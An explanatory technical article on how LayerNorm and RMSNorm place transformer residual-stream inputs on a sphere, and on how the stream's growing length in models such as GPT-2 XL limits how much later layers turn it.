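# Normalisation and the spherical geometry of the transformer residual stream

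## Transformer blocks, the residual stream and what normalisation does to a vector

A transformer is the neural network design behind almost every current large language model. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps one running vector, called the residual stream, for each token. This vector has d coordinates, where d is 1,600 in GPT-2 XL and 4,096 in Llama 3 8B. Before the other parts of the network use the vector, a normalisation layer rescales it to a standard length.

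Vectors of one fixed length form a sphere. The sphere approximation pictures the residual stream as a point moving on such a sphere, treating its direction at a given layer as its whole state and ignoring its length. Length here means the L2 norm of a vector, and direction means the vector divided by that norm. Interpretability researchers use a model's internal vectors to work out what it computes. They can ignore length if it carries no information about that computation, but otherwise an explanation in terms of directions will be incomplete.

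Most of the terminology here comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). An embedding table supplies the initial stream vector for each token. A stack of blocks follows, each containing an attention layer and then an MLP layer. The attention layer moves information between tokens. Each of its several heads assigns weights to the current token and the ones before it, then takes the weighted sum of a linear function of their vectors. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer processes each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by a matrix, passes each resulting number through a nonlinear function (these numbers are the layer's neurons), and multiplies by a second matrix. The stream changes only when a layer adds its output, called its contribution, so at any depth the stream equals the embedding plus every contribution so far.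 After the last block, the unembedding matrix turns the final vector into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary, which determine the probabilities of the next token.

### Normalising the input or normalising the stream

Write h for the stream vector of one token, f for an attention or MLP layer, and N for normalisation. (An attention layer also reads the vectors of other tokens, which this notation leaves out.) In a Pre-Norm transformer the update is

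h′ = h + f(N(h)).

The normalisation acts on a copy. The layer reads the copy, while the stream itself carries on with whatever length it had. The original transformer of 2017 used the other arrangement, Post-Norm:

h′ = N(h + f(h)).

A Post-Norm transformer normalises the stream itself after every addition, which resets the stream's length each time. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) says that Pre-Norm is now standard because Post-Norm has trouble with exploding gradients, which make training unstable. A Pre-Norm model also has one more normalisation between the last block and the unembedding.

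Pre-Norm does not constrain the length of the residual stream vector. Xiong, Yang and colleagues showed in *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (2020) that, at initialisation, the scale of the hidden vectors grows with depth under Pre-Norm but stays the same from layer to layer under Post-Norm.

Not every recent model fits one of the two formulas. Among the models that *LayerRoPE* (2026) covers, GPT-OSS 20B, Mistral 7B, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 3 8B are Pre-Norm, whereas Gemma 2 9B and GLM-4 9B normalise both the input and the output of a layer. OLMo 2 is a clearer exception because it normalises only the output. Its technical report, *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), gives the update as h′ = h + RMSNorm(f(h)), so each layer receives the raw stream, length included. (The attention layers of OLMo 2 also normalise their queries and keys, the vectors that heads compare to set their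 weights.) The sum h′ is not normalised, so its length remains free, although people sometimes call this arrangement Post-Norm too.

The placement of the normalisation matters when researchers split a model's computation into parts. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) splits the contribution of an attention layer in OLMo models between its heads. Leaving out the output normalisation gave a reconstruction of 3.05, where 1 would be exact, and including it gave 0.9999. Llama 3.1, which is Pre-Norm, needed no correction.

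### The geometry of LayerNorm and RMSNorm

Two normalisation layers are in common use. LayerNorm subtracts the mean μ of a vector's coordinates and divides by their standard deviation σ:

LayerNorm(x) = γ ⊙ (x − μ**1**) / √(σ² + ε) + β.

The symbol **1** stands for the vector whose coordinates are all one, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. Training sets the gain γ and the bias β. The small constant ε prevents division by zero. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, proposed a cheaper version that subtracts no mean and divides by the root mean square of the coordinates:

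RMSNorm(x) = γ ⊙ x / √(‖x‖²/d + ε).

The number in the denominator is the normalisation scale. The model computes it afresh for each token at each normalisation layer.

The geometry is easier to see with the gain set to one and the bias and ε set to zero. RMSNorm, the simpler case, then divides x by its root mean square, ‖x‖/√d, so the output is √d · x/‖x‖. This keeps the direction of x and sets its length to √d. The vectors of length √d in a d-dimensional space form a sphere of dimension d−1, just as the surface of a ball in three-dimensional space is two-dimensional.

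LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the coordinates, μ = (x·**1**)/d, from each coordinate. Since ‖**1**‖² = d, the vector μ**1** is the projection of x onto the all-ones vector **1**, so subtracting it leaves a vector Px perpendicular to **1**. The standard deviation σ is the root mean square of the coordinates of Px, which is ‖Px‖/√d, and dividing Px by σ gives the output √d · Px/‖Px‖. Every output has length √d and is perpendicular to **1**, so it lies on a (d−2)-dimensional sphere inside a (d−1)-dimensional hyperplane.

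Brody, Alon and Yahav (2023) set out this decomposition into a projection and a rescaling in *On the Expressivity Role of LayerNorm in Transformers' Attention*. *Traveling Words* (2023) calls the same set a sphere of dimension d−1, but that is the dimension of the hyperplane containing the sphere, and the sphere itself has dimension d−2.

The vector x = (3, 1, −1, 1), with d = 4, illustrates the difference between the two layers. Its mean is 1, so LayerNorm first produces (2, 0, −2, 0). The squares of these coordinates average 2, so the standard deviation is √2 and the output is (√2, 0, −√2, 0). For RMSNorm, the squares of the original coordinates average 3, so the output is x/√3, or about (1.73, 0.58, −0.58, 0.58). Both outputs have length √d = 2, but their directions differ by about 35° because LayerNorm removes the component of x along the all-ones vector, which accounts for a third of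 the squared length of x.

Multiplying x by ten changes neither output. Adding 5 to every coordinate gives (8, 6, 4, 6), which leaves the LayerNorm output unchanged but moves the RMSNorm output to about (1.30, 0.97, 0.65, 0.97). As Zhang and Sennrich described it, RMSNorm keeps the invariance to rescaling but gives up the invariance to shifting.

### Gain, bias and epsilon

The gain multiplies each coordinate by its own factor, which stretches the sphere into an ellipsoid. For RMSNorm, the ellipsoid's axes line up with the coordinate axes, and its semi-axes have lengths √d·|γᵢ|. *Sphere Retraction Normalizations* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2026) derives this in an appendix. The result is a sphere only when all the |γᵢ| are equal, which is usually true at the start of training, when every gain is 1, but generally not after training changes the gains.

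For LayerNorm, the gain also tilts the hyperplane. If the gain in the example is (2, 1, 1, 1), the output (√2, 0, −√2, 0) becomes (2√2, 0, −√2, 0), which is no longer perpendicular to (1, 1, 1, 1) but is perpendicular to the vector of inverse gains, (½, 1, 1, 1). Shirodkar and Narayanan (2026), in *Algebraic Dead Directions in LayerNorm Transformers*, prove that the output is perpendicular to the inverse-gain vector for any gain without zeros, and they checked this on 14 models at random initialisation. In the nine with LayerNorm, the direction in which the normalised vectors varied least matched the inverse-gain vector to four decimal places. The five with RMSNorm had no such direction, since RMSNorm never removes one. The ellipsoid that LayerNorm produces is therefore a slice through a larger one, and its axes do not in general line up with the coordinate axes. Riechers (2024), in *Geometry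 and Dynamics of LayerNorm*, derives them as the eigenvectors of a matrix built from the gain.

The bias, where there is one, simply moves the whole ellipsoid away from the origin.

All this sounds like a serious departure from a sphere, but most of it is bookkeeping. The next operation in an attention or MLP layer is a linear map. If z is the vector before gain and bias, and the layer multiplies by a matrix W and adds b, then

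W(γ ⊙ z + β) + b = (W diag(γ)) z + (Wβ + b).

Here diag(γ) is the matrix with the gains on its diagonal. A researcher can compute W diag(γ) and Wβ + b once, use them as the layer's weights and constant, and delete the normalisation's gain and bias without changing the model's outputs. Interpretability researchers call this folding. After folding, the layer's input lies exactly on a sphere, up to ε. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) gives the version for attention, in which RMSNorm followed by an attention layer is equivalent to a projection onto the unit sphere followed by an attention layer with different weights, which can also absorb the radius. The angle between two vectors before the gain generally differs from the angle after it, so a study that reports angles between normalised vectors has to specify whether it measured them before or after the gain.

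Folding cannot absorb the normalisation scale. Elhage and colleagues point out that subtracting the mean and multiplying by the gain are fixed linear operations, and that only the division depends on the input. For a single token at a single normalisation layer, the scale is one number that multiplies the whole vector. It differs across tokens and layers, so they treat it as a variable reweighting of the paths through the network. One drawback, they acknowledge, is that paths through different sets of layers become hard to compare.

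With ε included, the length of a LayerNorm output before gain and bias is √d · σ/√(σ² + ε), which is always less than √d, so points land inside the sphere. The default value of ε in PyTorch, a standard software library for neural networks, is 10⁻⁵, which gives a length of about 1.999995 instead of 2 in the worked example. The difference is noticeable only when σ is very small. When σ is about 0.003, so that σ² equals ε, the length drops to 71 per cent of √d. Riechers expects most points in practice to land very near the surface. Still, LayerNorm does not completely remove the effect of the input's length, since a shorter input lands slightly deeper inside the sphere than a longer one with the same direction.

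### The all-ones direction in trained models

The two layers gave quite different answers in the four-dimensional example. In trained models they mostly don't, so statements about spheres don't usually need two versions. There are two separate reasons for this.

One is algebraic and covers any Pre-Norm model with LayerNorm. Everything that reads the stream, including the unembedding, does so through a LayerNorm, which discards the all-ones component, so no part of the model uses that component. *Pre-RMSNorm and Pre-CRMSNorm Transformers* (Jiang, Gu and colleagues, 2023) uses this fact to convert such a model exactly to RMSNorm. The conversion centres each initial embedding, each column of every layer's output matrix and each output bias by subtracting the mean of the vector's entries from every entry. The stream then has mean zero at every depth. LayerNorm and RMSNorm are the same function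 on vectors with mean zero, so RMSNorm can replace LayerNorm everywhere. The converted model computes the same outputs, and in the paper's tests it took 1 to 10 per cent less time.

Converting a model from LayerNorm to RMSNorm doesn't show whether models trained with RMSNorm from the start use the all-ones direction, which they are free to do. *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (Gupta, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2026) measured this by passing one million tokens of Wikipedia text through seven models and recording the vectors before and after normalisation in every layer. Two of the models, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, use RMSNorm. The other five use LayerNorm: GPT-J 6B, Pythia 1.4B and 6.9B, GPT-Neo 1.3B and GPT-2 XL. In every model except GPT-2 XL, the stream vectors were on average at about 90° to the all-ones vector before any normalisation,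 with very little spread.

They also trained their own GPT-2-style models at four sizes, from 70 million to 1 billion parameters, once with each kind of normalisation. The angle to the all-ones direction averaged 90° at every checkpoint, and so did the angle to two vectors they had picked at random. This is what chance would produce, because two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically lie within about a degree of perpendicular. The models do not seem to avoid the all-ones direction, since nothing in training gives it a special role. Removing a component of the size typical for a random direction would shorten a vector by roughly 0.01 per cent. The standard deviation and the root mean square are then almost equal, so LayerNorm and RMSNorm produce nearly the same output and most analyses can treat them alike. The largest model they tested has 8 billion parameters, so applying this to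 bigger RMSNorm models is an extrapolation, though it looks fairly safe.

The exact conversion still applies to GPT-2 XL, but the raw length of its residual stream vectors includes a contribution from their mean, which no layer uses. Anyone measuring lengths or angles in that model should subtract the mean first.

### Three claims about spheres

Discussions of this geometry often run together three different claims:

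- the input to a layer lies on a sphere;
- at a given layer, the residual stream has nearly the same length for every token;
- only the direction of the stream matters to later computation.

In a Pre-Norm model, normalisation projects the copy of the residual stream that a layer reads onto the unit hypersphere, but leaves the stream itself unchanged. Loose wording makes the two easy to confuse. For example, a code comment in *layer_norm_pre.py*, from the widely used interpretability library TransformerLens, describes normalising as an operation that "projects the residual stream onto the unit hypersphere".

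The claim about inputs follows from algebra and is exact for any Pre-Norm model, up to gain, bias and ε. It fails for designs like OLMo 2, whose layers read the stream unnormalised. In a Pre-Norm model, a layer receives no information about the stream's length except through the small effect of ε, and the gain and bias cannot restore it because they are the same for every token. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) calls this "layernorm blindness". A LessWrong post, *Because of LayerNorm, Directions in GPT-2 MLP Layers are Monosemantic*, correctly limits the consequence to a single MLP layer, whose output depends only on the stream's direction.

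The formulas don't require the residual stream's length to be nearly constant across tokens. Normalisation gives the same output for two vectors with the same direction, even if one has length 10 and the other 1,000, so a model could work with lengths that differ a hundredfold between tokens. Whether the length is nearly constant across tokens has to be measured at each layer, and it could be so even if lengths grow with depth. If it were, the normalisation scale would hardly vary, so a researcher could replace it with a constant and treat the normalisation as linear. A vector's direction would also be enough to approximate the whole vector, because all tokens' vectors at that layer would have about the same known length.

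The sphere approximation itself is the claim that only the stream's direction matters to later computation. This does not follow from the claim that each layer's input depends only on direction. In the Pre-Norm update, the contribution f(N(h)) depends only on the direction of h, but the model adds it to h itself, so the direction of the sum also depends on the length of h. Suppose the stream has length 10 and a layer adds a perpendicular contribution of length 10. The stream turns by 45°. If the stream instead has length 100 and the same direction, the layer receives the same input and adds the same contribution, but the stream turns by less than 6°. The next layer therefore receives a different direction in the two cases. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* raises the related concern that a layer may contribute too little when the stream is long, because its input carries no information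 about the stream's length.

*Normalization in Attention Dynamics* (2025) gives a continuous version of this point for a simplified model in which tokens move under attention. The directions of the tokens are points moving on a sphere, and Pre-Norm and Post-Norm share the same velocity field up to a factor that sets each token's speed. This factor is constant under Post-Norm, but Pre-Norm divides the velocity by the token's length, so longer vectors change direction more slowly. Length therefore still affects how the directions change, even though the description tracks only directions. Because each token's movement depends on where the others are at the time, the differences in speed also change the paths the tokens follow.

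In a Pre-Norm model, the length of the residual stream stops mattering only after the last block. No more additions follow, and the stream is normalised before the unembedding, so the direction of the final vector alone determines the logits, again up to ε. At every earlier point, the stream's length affects how far the next addition turns it.

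## GPT-2 XL: growing vector lengths and the turn each block makes

A contribution of a given size turns a long residual stream vector less than a short one, so the vector's growth affects how much later layers can change its direction. In GPT-2 XL, a Pre-Norm model with 48 blocks, the vector's length grows almost fivefold over most of the network.

### What an addition does on the sphere

Let h be the stream vector of one token just before a layer adds its contribution v. Write r for the length of h and u for its direction, so that h = ru. The contribution splits in exactly one way into a radial part, parallel to u, and a tangential part, perpendicular to u. The dot product a = u·v gives the signed size of the radial part, which is negative when the contribution points partly against the stream. The tangential part is w = v − au, and b is its length. The sum is then

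h + v = (r + a)u + w.

The two terms on the right are perpendicular, so Pythagoras's theorem gives the new length, and the ratio of their lengths gives the turning angle θ between the old stream and the new one:

new length = √((r + a)² + b²), tan θ = b/(r + a).

The formula for θ assumes that r + a is positive. If the radial part pointed backwards and was longer than the stream vector, r + a would be negative and the block would move the vector into the opposite hemisphere.

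| Stream length r | Radial part a | Tangential part b | New length | Turning angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 5 | 11.2 | 26.6° |
| 10 | 5 | 5 | 15.8 | 18.4° |
| 10 | −5 | 5 | 7.1 | 45.0° |
| 50 | 0 | 5 | 50.2 | 5.7° |
| 100 | 0 | 5 | 100.1 | 2.9° |

A block turns the stream only if its contribution has a tangential part, b. The radial part also affects the size of the turn, because it changes the stream's length along its original direction, and the same b turns a longer vector less. A purely tangential contribution always lengthens the stream, so the stream can get shorter only if some layer's contribution has a radial part pointing opposite to it.

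For a contribution much shorter than the stream, the new length is close to r + a. Dividing the sum by r + a and dropping terms of second order in v/r gives the new direction:

u′ ≈ u + (I − uuᵀ)v/r.

The matrix I − uuᵀ removes the radial part of v and leaves w, so the direction moves by about w/r, an angle of b/r radians. At r = 50 this gives 5.7°, which matches the exact formula to one decimal place. At r = 10 it gives 28.6°, slightly more than the exact 26.6°.

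Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026), in *Feed-Forward Steering in Transformer Residual Dynamics*, write the same relation for a stream that changes continuously with depth. The radial part sets the rate at which r changes, and the tangential part divided by r sets the rate at which u changes. Liao (2026), in *Transformer as an Euler Discretization of Score-based Variational Flow*, derives the projection (I − uuᵀ)v without the factor 1/r, because the update normalises the stream to length one after every addition. Anyone applying this result to a Pre-Norm model has to put the factor back.

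The same split describes how a layer's input responds to a small change in the stream. In *The Geometry of Semantic Space*, Liang (2026) differentiates RMSNorm with ε included. Written for the usual placement of ε, the result shows that normalisation multiplies a small tangential change by √d/√(r² + dε) and a small radial change by √d·dε/(r² + dε)^(3/2). The second factor equals the first times dε/(r² + dε). With the dimension of GPT-2 XL (d = 1,600), ε = 10⁻⁵ and a stream of length 100, that ratio is about 1.6 millionths. Normalisation therefore scales tangential changes roughly in inverse proportion to the stream's length and removes radial changes almost entirely.

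### Direction and length together

A layer in a Pre-Norm model makes the same contribution (up to ε) regardless of the stream's length, so doubling h just before the layer roughly halves a small turn. With a = 0 and b = 5, the turn falls from 5.7° to 2.9° if the original length was 50, and from 26.6° to 14.0° if it was 10. Predicting what the model does next therefore requires both u and r.

The stream's length matters only relative to the contributions still to come. Doubling every embedding, together with the output weights and output biases of every layer, would double the stream and all the contributions. The turning angles and the model's predictions would stay the same, again up to ε. A length of 200 is therefore uninformative by itself, and raw lengths from two different models are not comparable. The ratio of a contribution to the stream it joins is comparable, and the turning angle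 depends on this ratio.

### Growth in GPT-2 XL

In 2023 the interpretability researchers Stefan Heimersheim and Alex Turner measured how the length of GPT-2 XL's stream vectors changes with depth. They ran dozens of prompts through the model, most of which GPT-4 had written to resemble GPT-2 XL's training text. After every block, they recorded the length of each token's vector, except at the first position, which behaves differently. Their software had rewritten the model's weights to give the stream mean zero, so the unused all-ones component did not inflate the lengths.

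The average vector length in GPT-2 XL rose from roughly 30 to over 200. Between blocks 5 and 41 it grew almost exponentially, by about 4.5 per cent per block. Heimersheim had earlier found faster-than-exponential growth in GPT-2 small, where the standard deviation of the stream's coordinates, which is proportional to its length, rose from about 2 to nearly 16 over 12 blocks. Models from the OPT, GPT-Neo and Pythia families also had long stretches of roughly exponential growth, although in some of them the vectors shortened near the end.

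Each layer receives an input of standard length, so the exponential growth can't come from longer inputs producing longer outputs, as it could if each layer were a fixed linear function of the stream. Heimersheim and Turner considered two other explanations. Later layers might have larger weights, so that they write longer vectors whatever their input. Alternatively, some property of the stream that survives normalisation, such as the number of separate features in it, might increase with depth and make the outputs longer.

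They tested the first mechanism on the attention layers by multiplying each head's value and output matrices together, which gives the linear map from a normalised input to the head's output. They then took the product's Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, which measures the typical output length for random inputs. These norms rose with depth at about the same rate as the actual attention contributions. For the MLP layers, they fed in random vectors, normalised in the usual way and drawn from the same distribution at every depth. The output norms grew at the expected rate between blocks 30 and 43.

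Since the random inputs did not depend on depth, the growth in these outputs must come from the weights. This is good evidence for the first mechanism, but it is incomplete. Random inputs produced longer outputs than real ones, about five times longer for attention. No individual MLP weight matrix grew at the expected rate. Instead, the share of active neurons rose with depth over part of the network, even for random inputs. Heimersheim and Turner concluded that a large part of the growth comes from the weights, but that they did not fully understand how.

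### What 4.5 per cent per block implies

Growth of 4.5 per cent per block multiplies the stream's length by 1.045³⁶, or about 4.9, over 36 blocks. A feature that an early layer writes into the stream is a vector along some direction that represents a piece of information. If no later layer changes it, it keeps its absolute length while the stream grows, so by block 41 its share of the stream's length is about a fifth of what it was at block 5. Later layers receive the normalised stream, so the feature shrinks by the same factor in their input.

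The growth rate alone does not determine the turning angle, because a short radial contribution can lengthen the stream as much as a much longer tangential one. A purely radial contribution that produces this growth is only 4.5 per cent of the stream's length and does not turn the stream. For a purely tangential contribution, b/r must be √(1.045² − 1), or about 30 per cent, which turns the stream by about 17°. Heimersheim and Turner found that perpendicular additions of the size they observed would produce much less growth than they measured. The contributions must therefore have pointed partly along the stream, so the turn per block in GPT-2 XL is probably smaller than 17°.

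In thousands of dimensions, each turn can go in a new direction, so 36 turns of 17° do not add up to more than a full circle. If every contribution were perpendicular both to the current stream and to the stream at block 5, the angle between the stream at block 5 and at block 41 would be about 78°, the angle whose cosine is 1/4.9.

For tangential contributions to turn the stream by the same angle at every depth, each must be the same fraction of the stream's current length, so the length must grow exponentially. Contributions of constant length would produce slower growth. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) considers independent contributions of length one, whose sum after L layers has an expected squared length of L. A further layer would then have to write a vector of length about √L to overwrite that sum. With one such contribution per block,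 the stream would grow about 2.9-fold between blocks 5 and 41, compared with 4.9-fold in GPT-2 XL.

### Overshadowing and cancelling

Heimersheim and Turner favour the explanation that training produces such large weights because normalisation makes it hard for a layer to cancel an old feature but easy to overshadow it. To cancel a feature, a layer must write its exact negative, which requires the feature's absolute size, but the layer only receives its size relative to the stream. Suppose a layer erases a feature correctly when the stream has length 30. If the stream has length 60 and contains the same feature, the feature is half as strong in the layer's input, and a layer that responds in proportion erases only half of it. Overshadowing doesn't require the absolute size, because new features only have to be larger than old ones.

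Vectors get shorter near the end of some GPT-Neo and Pythia models, which was surprising because lengths would rarely fall if models couldn't cancel features. Heimersheim and Turner suggested that a model might predict its normalisation scale well enough to cancel features approximately. The first token in GPT-2 XL gives this some support. Its stream vector gets shorter in the late blocks, and its scale is easy to predict because the token can attend only to itself, so the vector is nearly the same in every prompt.

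Readers of the 2023 results offered other explanations. One noted that the falls came in the last two blocks and that these models use a different tokenizer from GPT-2, so the falls might be a side effect of preparing the stream for the unembedding. By the same reasoning, the first block should look odd too, but it didn't. Another reader connected the growth with exploding and vanishing gradients. Heimersheim doubted this, since every layer's output in a Pre-Norm model has a direct path to the logits. A third suggested that gradient descent changes the last layers most, but the simulation offered in support did not produce exponential growth, as its author conceded.

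Later measurements count against this explanation. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) measured the cosine between each contribution and the stream it joins in Llama 3.1 70B. The cosine was positive in some early layers and then negative for most of the first half of the network, meaning that contributions there had a negative radial part. The stream still grew rapidly with depth. Layers in a large Pre-Norm model can evidently write against the stream routinely, so it seems wrong to attribute the growth to an inability to cancel. However, a negative cosine with the whole stream does not prove that a layer removes a particular feature cleanly, and Csordás and colleagues warn that features sharing directions make the cosine harder to interpret. The weaker claim that exact cancellation requires knowing the scale still holds, because it follows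 from the algebra.

The need to keep later layers influential explains the growth without reference to cancelling. As the stream gets longer, a layer has to write more to have the same effect, and its output then lengthens the stream for the next layer. Weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, works against this, but *Learning in Compact Spaces* suggests that the gains of the normalisation layers supply the extra size, and developers often exempt those gains from weight decay. *LayerRoPE* reports that the gains change systematically with depth in 16 language models, with about 99 per cent of their coordinates following a shared trajectory from layer to layer. This is consistent with the gains supplying the extra size, but doesn't show that they cause the growth.

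### Smaller turns in the second half of current models

The contributions grew roughly in proportion to the stream in GPT-2 XL, but not in Llama 3.1 70B. Csordás and colleagues divided the length of each contribution by the length of the stream, averaging over ten problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. The ratio was steady through the first half of the network and dropped sharply around the middle, most of all for attention. It rose again only in the last few layers. The cosines turned positive at about the depth where the ratio dropped. Both changes reduce the turning angle θ, given by tan θ = b/(r + a), because the lower ratio shrinks b relative to r and the positive cosines make a greater than zero.

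They then skipped one layer at a time and measured how much the later layers' contributions changed. Skipping a layer in the second half changed those contributions much less than skipping one in the first half. Part of this follows from the geometry, since removing a small turn leaves the next layers with almost the same input. But the second-half layers mattered about as much for the current token's prediction as the early ones did. Small turns can evidently change the unembedding's output a lot, so a small turning angle doesn't prove that a layer has little effect.

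Researchers call the weakening of deep layers the "curse of depth", and *DepthBench* (2026) lists "Pre-LN dilution" as another name for it. In controlled experiments, *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) compared Pre-Norm models of the same width but different depths. Deeper models had a larger variance in the stream at the last layer, and their individual layers were less useful and more redundant. The models also differed in their total number of parameters.

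In *Disentangling Representation Evolution in Transformers through Directional Decomposition*, He, Zhang and Yan (2026) split contributions into radial and tangential parts in models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, and found substantial radial parts throughout. To test the parts separately, they rescaled one part of every contribution in Qwen3 1.7B while leaving the other unchanged, and measured perplexity, which rises as a model's predictions get worse. Removing the tangential parts of the attention contributions raised perplexity by tens of thousands, and removing those of the MLP contributions raised it by millions.

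Radial edits did far less damage, but they still hurt performance. Removing the radial parts of the attention contributions lowered scores on seven standard benchmarks. For the MLP layers, perplexity rose quickly once He and colleagues amplified the radial parts beyond their original size or reversed them. Since a radial edit only changes r + a, the length along the old direction, these effects show that length matters to later computation.

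The ablations by Mudarisov and colleagues support the same conclusion for MLP layers. In six models, from GPT-2 to Llama 3 8B, they kept either only the tangential part or only the radial part of each MLP contribution. Keeping only the tangential part left the loss closer to the full model's than any other ablation they tried. The models did about as badly with only the radial part as with no MLP layers.

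Attention alone accounts for only part of the turn that a whole block makes. The cosine between the tangential part of the attention contribution and the actual change in direction was 0.59 in GPT-2 and 0.37 in Llama 3 8B. Much of the turn therefore comes from the MLP layer, especially in Llama 3 8B.

### Limiting the size of contributions

If growth weakens later layers, an obvious remedy is to limit the size of each layer's output. *Peri-LN* (2025) studies models that, like Gemma 2, normalise each layer's output as well as its input. It reports that hidden states in ordinary Pre-Norm models can grow exponentially during training. Normalised outputs lie on a fixed ellipsoid, which limits their length. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) proves that, with normalised outputs, the size of the stream grows at most linearly with depth and its variance at most quadratically.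 It finds no such bound for Pre-Norm.

A bound on length does not keep the turns from shrinking. If the stream consisted of ℓ perpendicular contributions of equal length, the next one would turn it by the angle whose tangent is 1/√ℓ. That is 26.6° after 4 contributions and 7.1° after 64. Larger gains in later layers could compensate, at the price of faster growth. (Designs that reset the stream to a fixed length after each addition escape this trade-off.)

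LayerNorm Scaling keeps Pre-Norm but divides the normalised input of layer ℓ by √ℓ, which slows the growth in vector length in later layers. *IMU-1* (2026) adopts it so that deeper layers can have a proportional effect on the output. The evidence that it works this way is mixed. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) tested it with three measures of how much a model uses its later layers and found no discernible gain over ordinary Pre-Norm. Interventions on later layers even had smaller downstream effects than in the unmodified model.

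*LayerRoPE*, by contrast, lets the stream grow. Its learned schedule scales down each layer's input and amplifies its output. In a model with 1.3 billion parameters, the stream's variance became 4 to 100 times that of the unmodified model. The method nevertheless raised the accuracy of vision transformers by up to 0.9 percentage points. Long stream vectors therefore need not be a problem in themselves, as one would expect if only the size of each layer's contribution relative to the stream matters.

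### Tokens travelling along a sphere

In *Traveling Words*, Raul Molina pictures each token as a particle that moves across a sphere as it passes through the network. It starts near the embedding of the current word, and each layer moves it along the surface until it arrives near the embedding of the next word. Molina argues that all layers share one vector space, so their normalisations project onto the same sphere. Attention and MLP layers provide candidate directions for the movement, and the unembedding identifies which word the particle has ended up near.

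The main illustration traces the word "one" in the sentence "To kill two birds with one stone" through GPT-2 small. After every block, Molina applied the model's final normalisation to the stream vector and plotted the result in three dimensions with UMAP, a method for drawing high-dimensional data. The path starts near "one" and ends near "stone". The plot fairly shows how the prediction develops, because the final normalisation and the unembedding depend only on the vector's direction.

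However, the particle's plotted positions on the sphere are normalised copies of the residual stream vector, and the model never passes these copies on to the next block. Molina's update equation adds each contribution to the unnormalised vector. Token embeddings in GPT-2 small have an average length of about 4, while the sphere has a radius of about 27.7, so the vectors don't start on it. *Traveling Words* also says that Pre-Norm keeps the magnitude of the hidden states bounded with respect to depth. If this means that the length stops growing, it is hard to reconcile with the roughly eightfold growth that Heimersheim found in the same model.

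Leaving out length can make a path easier to interpret. Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026), in *The Geometry of Inference in Transformer Residual Streams*, compared the intermediate vectors of six models with the final vectors they led to. In the middle layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, the direction moved closer to its final value while the straight-line distance to the final vector hardly changed. This happened because distance depends on both direction and length. If s is the current length divided by the final length, and c is the cosine between the two vectors, then the squared distance divided by the squared final length is s² + 1 − 2sc. If s rises from 0.2 to 0.8 and c rises from 0.1 to 0.4, this stays at exactly 1, although the angle to the final vector falls from 84° to 66°. Projecting the vectors onto a sphere shows this change in direction but leaves out the fourfold growth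 in length.

A path on the sphere can describe a computation that has already happened, but predicting the next step also requires the stream's length, which the path omits. The average length in GPT-2 XL ranges from about 30 to about 200. A tangential contribution of length 30 turns a stream of length 30 by 45°, but it turns a stream of length 200 by only 8.5°.

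## How much vector lengths vary between tokens

The sphere approximation becomes less accurate when tokens at the same layer have vectors of different lengths. The growth across layers in GPT-2 XL doesn't by itself rule it out, because every token could still have the same length at a given layer, say 30 after block 5 and 147 after block 41.

The coefficient of variation, or relative spread, of the vector lengths is their standard deviation divided by their mean. A modest spread causes modest errors in angle. For example, an update that turns the stream by 5.7° would turn it by 5.3° if the stream were 8 per cent longer, and by 6.2° if it were 8 per cent shorter.

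### The spread that high dimensions predict

There is a general reason to expect similar lengths in a space with thousands of dimensions. Suppose the d coordinates of a vector are independent draws from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and variance s². The squared length is then a sum of d terms, each with mean s² and variance 2s⁴, so it has mean ds² and standard deviation s²√(2d). Its relative spread is √(2/d). A small relative change in a length produces twice that change in its square, so the relative spread of the length itself is about half as large:

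√(2/d) / 2 = 1/√(2d).

This gives 1.8 per cent for GPT-2 XL (d = 1,600) and 1.1 per cent for a model with d = 4,096.

Coordinates in a trained model are correlated, which widens the spread. Rotating the axes turns correlated Gaussian coordinates into independent ones with different variances λ₁, …, λ_d. The same steps then give 1/√(2D), where

D = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ².

The effective dimension D equals d if all the variances are equal and falls to 1 if a single direction has all the variance. When D is 50, the spread is 10 per cent, however many coordinates the vector has.

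Both formulas assume that the vectors share no common component. If all tokens share a long vector m and each adds a small deviation, only the part of the deviation along m changes the length much. A perpendicular deviation 30 per cent as long as m lengthens the vector by less than 5 per cent. Lengths can be nearly equal even when tokens differ in only a few directions, so a small measured spread doesn't prove that the Gaussian picture is right.

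### Measurements at the last token of a prompt

Guda's August 2026 preprint, *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, compares the Gaussian prediction with trained models. Its main experiments cover eighteen models, but the length measurements use seven, from Gemma 2B to Llama 70B. Guda ran 40 short prompts through each of the seven, recorded the vector at the final token of every prompt, and averaged the results over layers.

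The spreads were between 2.3 and 3.6 per cent, or 2.3 to 3.2 times the prediction for independent coordinates. If the zero-mean formula applied, they would correspond to effective dimensions of roughly 390 to 950. Guda also fitted a power law to spread against width and got an exponent of −0.50 ± 0.18, where the formula gives −0.5. This agreement is only limited support for the formula, because the fit uses five models whose widths differ by little more than a factor of two. It leaves out the base model and Llama 70B, which Guda ran at reduced precision. Llama 70B, the widest of the seven, had the largest ratio to the prediction, and Guda attributes this to the reduced precision.

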